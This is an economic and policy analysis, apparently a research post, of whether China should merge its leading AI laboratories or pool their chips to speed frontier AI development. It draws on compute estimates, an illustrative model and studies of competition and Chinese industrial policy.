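On balance, the model behind China's earlier national projects is better suited to matching what American companies have already done than to reaching AGI before them. It is best suited to supplying chips, which is where Beijing is using it.

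Recent AI history also gives some evidence of what happens when the state has to pick a winner early. If Beijing had merged its AI laboratories in 2021, it would probably have put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in charge, since the academy already belonged to the state and had just announced Wu Dao 2.0. It could not have chosen DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

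## Would merging the laboratories speed up or slow down progress?

A merger would probably give China a stronger model within a year or so, because one laboratory could train on chips that are now split among a dozen firms. After that, its effect on progress would depend on how much it slowed the search for better methods, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### What could a merger save?

The most obvious gain from a merger is a larger training run. If China's leading firm controls 15% of the country's roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents, it could use at most about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 150-day run. A merged laboratory with half the country's chips could use up to 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 3.3 times as much. No laboratory would stop all its other work to reach these limits, but the ratio is a fair estimate of how much concentration would increase the compute available for a single run.

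*Assessing China's AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities* (Dohmen, 2024) summarises a workshop whose participants made this argument before DeepSeek became famous. They thought China had so many developers that its investment and compute were spread too thin. By August 2024, regulators had approved more than 180 large language models. The participants suggested that China might advance a few companies by pooling resources, but doubted that this would bring large returns.

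American firms are concentrating compute by buying it. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, because the revenue and funding of OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly. Chinese firms have less to spend. The six leading ones earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Chinese firm that wanted half the country's chips would almost certainly need the state's help.

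A merger would also reduce repeated work. ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia, for example, thinks a company would have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 71 billion parameters per token, like Qwen4-Max, would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times GPT-4's training compute. If five firms each did this separately, merging them could save four-fifths of the total. Papers and open weights already spread many of the successes. A shared record of failed experiments would save more work, though outsiders can't tell how much.

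### What could it damage?

Separate firms can make different mistakes. When ByteDance's staff disagreed about technical direction, the result affected only ByteDance. In a merged laboratory, one research director would settle such disputes for nearly everyone, and an idea the director disliked might get no chips.

A merger could also weaken the incentive to innovate. A company that already dominates its market gains less from a better product, because the new product mostly replaces its existing sales. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace this "replacement effect" to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A Chinese national laboratory would still have American rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Its customers there would have few alternatives, so the pressure to improve would have to come from officials.

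Officials would bring other kinds of pressure. When DeepSeek's training on Huawei's chips failed, it could go back to Nvidia's, but the managers of a state project might have had to keep trying with Huawei's. They would also have reason to choose goals they were sure of meeting, since the people reviewing their work would control their careers.

The merger would take time. Each firm has its own training code, data and model designs. The new managers would have to decide which to keep, and the teams whose work they dropped would need months to learn another team's.

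A merger also wouldn't free the chips that serve users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao passed 100 million daily users during the Spring Festival in February 2026, according to Fortune China (2026). Chinese models process 140 trillion tokens each day. If the average model uses 20 billion parameters per token and the chips run at 20% of their peak speed, this takes about 320,000 H100s, a sixth of the AI compute that officials counted in March. The estimate is rough, but demand has grown so fast that serving users will probably take more chips next year, even if the laboratories merge.

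### An illustrative model

A simple model helps to compare the gains with the losses. It is only an illustration, and some of its inputs are guesses.

Suppose the leading firm has a share *s* of national compute, and a merger raises this to 50%. If the compute used to train frontier models grows *g*-fold a year, the merger saves the time that this growth would have taken:

gain in years = ln(0.5/*s*) ÷ ln *g*

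With *s* = 15% and *g* = 4.5, the gain is about 0.8 years.

The loss comes from slower progress in algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and the model assumes that they normally reduce it threefold each year. Suppose the merger cuts the logarithm of that rate by 30%, so that the yearly improvement falls from 3-fold to about 2.2-fold. The merged laboratory started with 3.3 times the compute, and it loses that advantage once its algorithms are 3.3 times worse than they would have been:

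years until the gain is used up = ln(0.5/*s*) ÷ (0.3 × ln 3)

The answer is about 3.7 years. From then on, China would be worse off than if the firms had stayed separate.

These inputs can be compared with Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, which puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5-fold a year, with a range of 4 to 6. Growth may slow because part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, which is a reasonable lower bound for *g*.

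The leading firm's share is harder to estimate. ByteDance's planned spending for 2026 would buy about 440,000 H100-equivalents at the unit cost of the VNET campus in Ulanqab, or more than a quarter of what China adds in a year. But ByteDance spends some of this money abroad and on other things. A laboratory also may not get much of its parent's compute. Epoch AI points out that Google rents out a large part of its chips or uses them outside Google DeepMind. ByteDance's researchers could plausibly have a 15% share, and DeepSeek or Moonshot might have 5%.

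The table shows the effect of changing the inputs from the values above. The 23% loss from mixed chips is the worst result Tang and colleagues reported for mixed clusters with an ordinary amount of text per step.

| Change to the inputs | One-time gain (years) | Years until the gain is used up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| *g* = 6 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| *g* = 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| *s* = 5% | 1.5 | 7.0 |
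| *s* = 30% | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| Mixed chips lose 23% of their speed | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| Algorithmic progress cut by 10% | 0.80 | 11 |
| Algorithmic progress cut by 50% | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| *s* = 5%, progress cut by 10% | 1.5 | 21 |
| *s* = 30%, 23% chip loss, progress cut by 50% | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The growth rate *g* does not affect the last column, because it determines how much time a given number of chips saves but not how long slower research takes to cancel that gain. Hardware losses matter moderately. The result depends mostly on the cut to algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured and which could plausibly be 10% or 50%. The cut could even be negative, if sharing unpublished work speeds up research by more than the loss of rivalry slows it down. The benefit of merging would then be permanent.

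The time horizon matters almost as much. With the starting values, a merged laboratory would still be well ahead of the separate firms after two years. Someone could therefore favour a merger despite a 30% slowdown if they expect the race to AGI to end by 2028, but should not if they expect it to last until 2035.

Disruption is one of two things that make the merger less attractive than the table suggests. If algorithmic work stopped for six months while the laboratories combined, the pause alone would use up nearly half the gain, and the rest would last about two more years.

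The leading firm's share would probably also grow without a merger. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, while chip sales have grown 2.5-fold and the length of runs 1.4-fold. The remaining 1.4-fold growth presumably comes from developers putting a larger share of the world's chips into their biggest runs. At that rate, a Chinese firm's share would grow from 15% to 50% in about three and a half years with no merger. If the merger also cut algorithmic progress by 30%, the merger's gain would disappear in less than two years.

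The gain is also smaller when measured against overall progress, because a laboratory improves through better algorithms as well as more chips. If we count both, 3.3 times the compute is equivalent to five or six months of progress. That would roughly close the six-month gap between DeepCent and OpenBrain in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, at least for a while.

### Several approaches or several firms?

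In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson used the example of a fighter aircraft to show why building several designs at once can be cheaper than choosing one. In his example, as described in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes 20 more months to finish. A poor design costs another $100 million and takes 50 more months.

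| Prototypes built at once | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because it raises the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three is best.

Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out: building one prototype, dropping it if it disappoints and then trying another. With up to three tries, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the work takes 65.7 months. Funding more approaches at once therefore makes more sense when an early result is worth more, and people who believe in a race to AGI value early results highly.

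In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) says the Air Force should use parallel efforts when it wants a large technical advance, is very unsure which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Small AI experiments meet all three conditions. The largest training runs don't meet the last one, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP occupies about 190,000 H100s for five months. China could run thousands of small experiments but not a dozen runs of that size.

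A single organization can pursue several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did. A merged AI laboratory could test many ideas on small models and use the best ones in its one enormous training run.

A dozen firms may also be trying fewer than a dozen distinct approaches. In one of Scherer's examples, each approach has a 5% chance of success, so it takes 60 attempts to be 95% sure of at least one success. That calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Chinese developers read one another's papers, and nearly all of them train similar large language models, so they could all make the same mistake.

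The case for separate firms therefore rests on how managers behave when resources are short. The Manhattan Project had a wartime budget, but a Chinese AI project would be short of chips, and every chip it gave to an unpopular idea would delay the popular one. A director with full authority could still protect a few unpopular ideas, but today nobody has to, because people can start their own laboratories without a rival's permission, as Liang Wenfeng did with DeepSeek.

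### Does competition produce more innovation?

Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly in ordinary industries. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) examined 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by later citations, and took low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting rose with competition until margins fell to about 5%, close to the middle of the sample, and then declined. The paper found the same pattern for changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation and the European single market.

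Their explanation is that firms at the same technical level innovate to escape competition with one another, while a firm that has fallen behind may give up if competition would take away the profits from catching up. Both descriptions fit parts of Chinese AI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are close enough to spur one another on. But after two years of price cuts, a weaker developer may see no profit in catching up, as 01.AI apparently concluded when it stopped training very large models. Some consolidation might therefore help, but merging all the leading firms would go much further, to the end of the curve where there is the least competition.

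Later research has produced mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen report a negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. They think the upside-down U has held up reasonably well, and that more competition usually means more innovation. They also cite two studies more relevant to mergers. One found that innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T. The other found that American companies innovated more while they belonged to cartels than after prosecutors broke up the cartels, apparently because the members had more money for research.

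The cartel result suggests that rivalry doesn't always help, especially for start-ups that can't afford chips. But none of these studies covers a government merging an industry's main research teams to catch up with foreign competitors. They make some slowdown more likely than not, but don't indicate whether it would be closer to 10% or 50%.

### What happened when China concentrated support or merged firms?

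Evidence from China's own industrial policy is more relevant politically, but it comes from manufacturing, which is less like AI research. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) used data on all medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 to test whether subsidies work better when many firms in an industry share them. Spreading subsidies perfectly evenly, rather than giving them all to one firm, was associated with productivity 3.9 percentage points higher. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they left out each firm's own subsidy when measuring how widely the money was spread. The result suggests that Beijing should be wary of giving everything to one champion, but the study measured how efficiently factories made existing products, so it is weaker evidence about research that needs a minimum number of chips to work at all.

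Chinese officials also have a poor record of choosing which companies to support. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018, when direct subsidies to them grew from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. The money tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity growth then worsened. Even subsidies for research and innovation didn't improve productivity growth. Employment did rise, so officials may have been paying for jobs. The study is largely descriptive, and a national AGI project would have a clearer purpose than these subsidies, but the findings give little reason to trust officials to choose a single laboratory.

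The best-documented forced merger is in China's cigarette industry. In 2002 the country's tobacco regulator ordered small state-owned manufacturers to close and encouraged medium-sized ones to merge, hoping to gain scale and efficiency. The number of manufacturers fell from 340 in 1999 to 167 in 2006. *Market Structure, Oligopsony Power, and Productivity* (Rubens, 2023) compared local markets that the policy consolidated with those it didn't. Factory productivity fell by 5%, which could have been chance. But total productivity fell by 42% in the affected provinces relative to the others, because the surviving manufacturers had more power over tobacco farmers and the industry used its leaf less efficiently. The price of leaf fell by half compared with other markets.

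The farmers could sell only within their own county, so fewer cigarette manufacturers meant fewer buyers. Although AI research has little in common with making cigarettes, China's AI researchers would be in a similar position if one laboratory employed most of them and they needed permission to go abroad. The laboratory could pay them less or ignore their ideas, and talented students might choose another field. Rubens also notes that other studies found consolidation made Chinese industries more productive, but suspects that some of those studies counted lower input prices as greater efficiency.

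The evidence from ordinary acquisitions is more favorable. Wang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *A Research on the Effect of Artificial Intelligence Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that Chinese listed companies innovated more efficiently and more cheaply after AI-related acquisitions between 2012 and 2023. Wu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *The impact of mergers and acquisitions on technological innovation in state-owned enterprises*, found that listed state companies applied for more patents after acquisitions, particularly when they bought private firms. This is evidence for merging the laboratories, and it suggests that state ownership doesn't necessarily ruin a private research team. But the buyers in these studies chose targets that suited them, and they still had competitors afterwards. Patent applications are also a weak measure of success in AI, where firms publish many of their best ideas.

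Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is the closest precedent in frontier AI. Google announced it in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model that December, so merging two large laboratories need not halt their work. It is much harder to tell whether the merger helped, because Google was also spending heavily on chips and responding to ChatGPT, and nobody knows what the two laboratories would have built separately. A Chinese merger would also start from different conditions. DeepSeek and Alibaba have different owners, whereas Google already owned both of its laboratories. A national laboratory would also have no serious domestic rival, while Google still had to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

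### Would the state have chosen DeepSeek?

DeepSeek, which rose without state money, is the usual example of a laboratory that officials would have overlooked. When it started in 2023, they would have had no reason to choose it over better-known laboratories. Moonshot is a weaker example of private success, since WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of its Chinese operating company to government bodies.

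One success among many attempts doesn't show that the resources were well spent, however. China has about 5,100 AI firms, according to Lin. Most don't train large models, but those that tried and failed used scarce chips and researchers that the leaders could have put to better use. In INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*, the economist Ming Liao doubts that China needs so many language models but expects the survivors of the competition to be very strong. This is plausible, but it doesn't account for the chips and researchers that the losers used.

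*Picking winners in China* compared subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones and found that subsidies encouraged innovation in high-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance. A government might accept poor average results if a few firms became enormously valuable innovators, but the paper did not find payoffs large enough to justify this. That is a serious problem for cities subsidising firms in the hope of producing another DeepSeek, but it matters less for DeepSeek's private competitors, whose investors bore the losses and could stop paying. Some of the losing firms' experience also survived, as when much of 01.AI's team went to work with Alibaba.

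A fair test compares the market's record with the choice officials would have made. If they had picked at random among a dozen developers in 2023, they would have had about an 8% chance of backing any particular one. Officials know much more in 2026, so DeepSeek's history is a better argument against merging the laboratories in 2023 than against merging them now.

But the leading laboratory keeps changing. If officials had given DeepSeek half the country's chips in early 2025, when its R1 model was famous around the world, Moonshot might have lacked the chips to train Kimi K3, and Xiaomi might never have become a serious developer. DeepSeek might, however, have used those chips to build a better model than either company did. Nobody can test this, but an official who merges the firms has to bet that the current leader will remain the best choice for years.

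### What if AI does the research?

AI that automates research would make concentrating chips more attractive, because a laboratory could use extra chips to run more AI researchers. But the gains have limits. In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3 in March 2027. The copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, yet bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding mean that algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Overall progress only doubles, because the scenario attributes about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more compute.

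Running all those copies takes about 6% of OpenBrain's compute. A Chinese firm with a good enough model could therefore run a large automated workforce without a merger, although it would have fewer chips for the experiments its workforce designed.

In the illustrative model, a merger that slows research would erode the merged laboratory's advantage sooner if algorithms were improving quickly. If they improved at four times the usual pace and the merger cut that pace by 30%, the laboratory would lose its advantage in about 11 months, compared with 3.7 years if the same cut applied to the usual pace. But the laboratory would also have 3.3 times as many chips for research. If those chips alone made research at least 43% faster, they would cancel the 30% cut, and the laboratory would keep its advantage indefinitely.

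Nobody knows whether merging the laboratories would speed up progress. If the number of experiments researchers can run limits progress, tripling their chips could easily speed it up by 43%. More chips would help less if the main limit is judgement about which experiments to run. If AI models do the research, thousands of copies of one model might also overlook the same idea, while firms with different models would be less likely to. Automating research therefore strengthens the case for concentrating chips more than the case for relying on a single team or model.

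### Could China pool the chips and leave the firms alone?

In the model, the one-time gain comes entirely from chips, and the losses come from the merger's effects on research. Beijing could try to get the gain without the losses by lending the leading firm its rivals' chips. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Take-off" scenario, one company gets a fivefold increase this way, which would be worth about 1.1 years of growth at *g* = 4.5.

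A smaller loan of chips would achieve much of this. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of compute, raising the leader's share of the country's chips from 15% to 30% gives 58% of the gain from raising it to 50%, and leaves 85% of the chips where they are. The other firms would have fewer chips for their own experiments. If that slowed algorithmic progress by 5%, the slowdown would take more than 12 years to cancel the gain of about five and a half months.

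Beijing could also reserve one very large cluster for frontier training and give firms five-month turns on it, awarding each turn to the firm with the best results from smaller models. This resembles the "race-track" selection in the 15th Five-Year Plan. The arrangement would suit a field in which the leader keeps changing, and officials could correct a bad choice within months. Firms could keep hiring, publishing and disagreeing as they do now.

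Pooling chips would not give firms access to one another's failed experiments or training data. Firms could also share some of this without merging. The state could pay for one large collection of synthetic data and give it to every developer, which would save most of the repeated computation in Zhu's example. Getting firms to share failed experiments is harder, because a firm that reports them honestly helps its competitors and gets nothing in return. A merger would make this sharing more likely if the former rivals trusted one another enough to talk.

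Lending chips also means taking them from someone. Alibaba and ByteDance have more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot and train competing models, so they would want a lot in return for letting a rival use them. New chips would be easier to share, since no firm would have to give up chips it already had. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong and sent them all to one firm with 15% of China's AI compute, that firm's share would rise to about a third.
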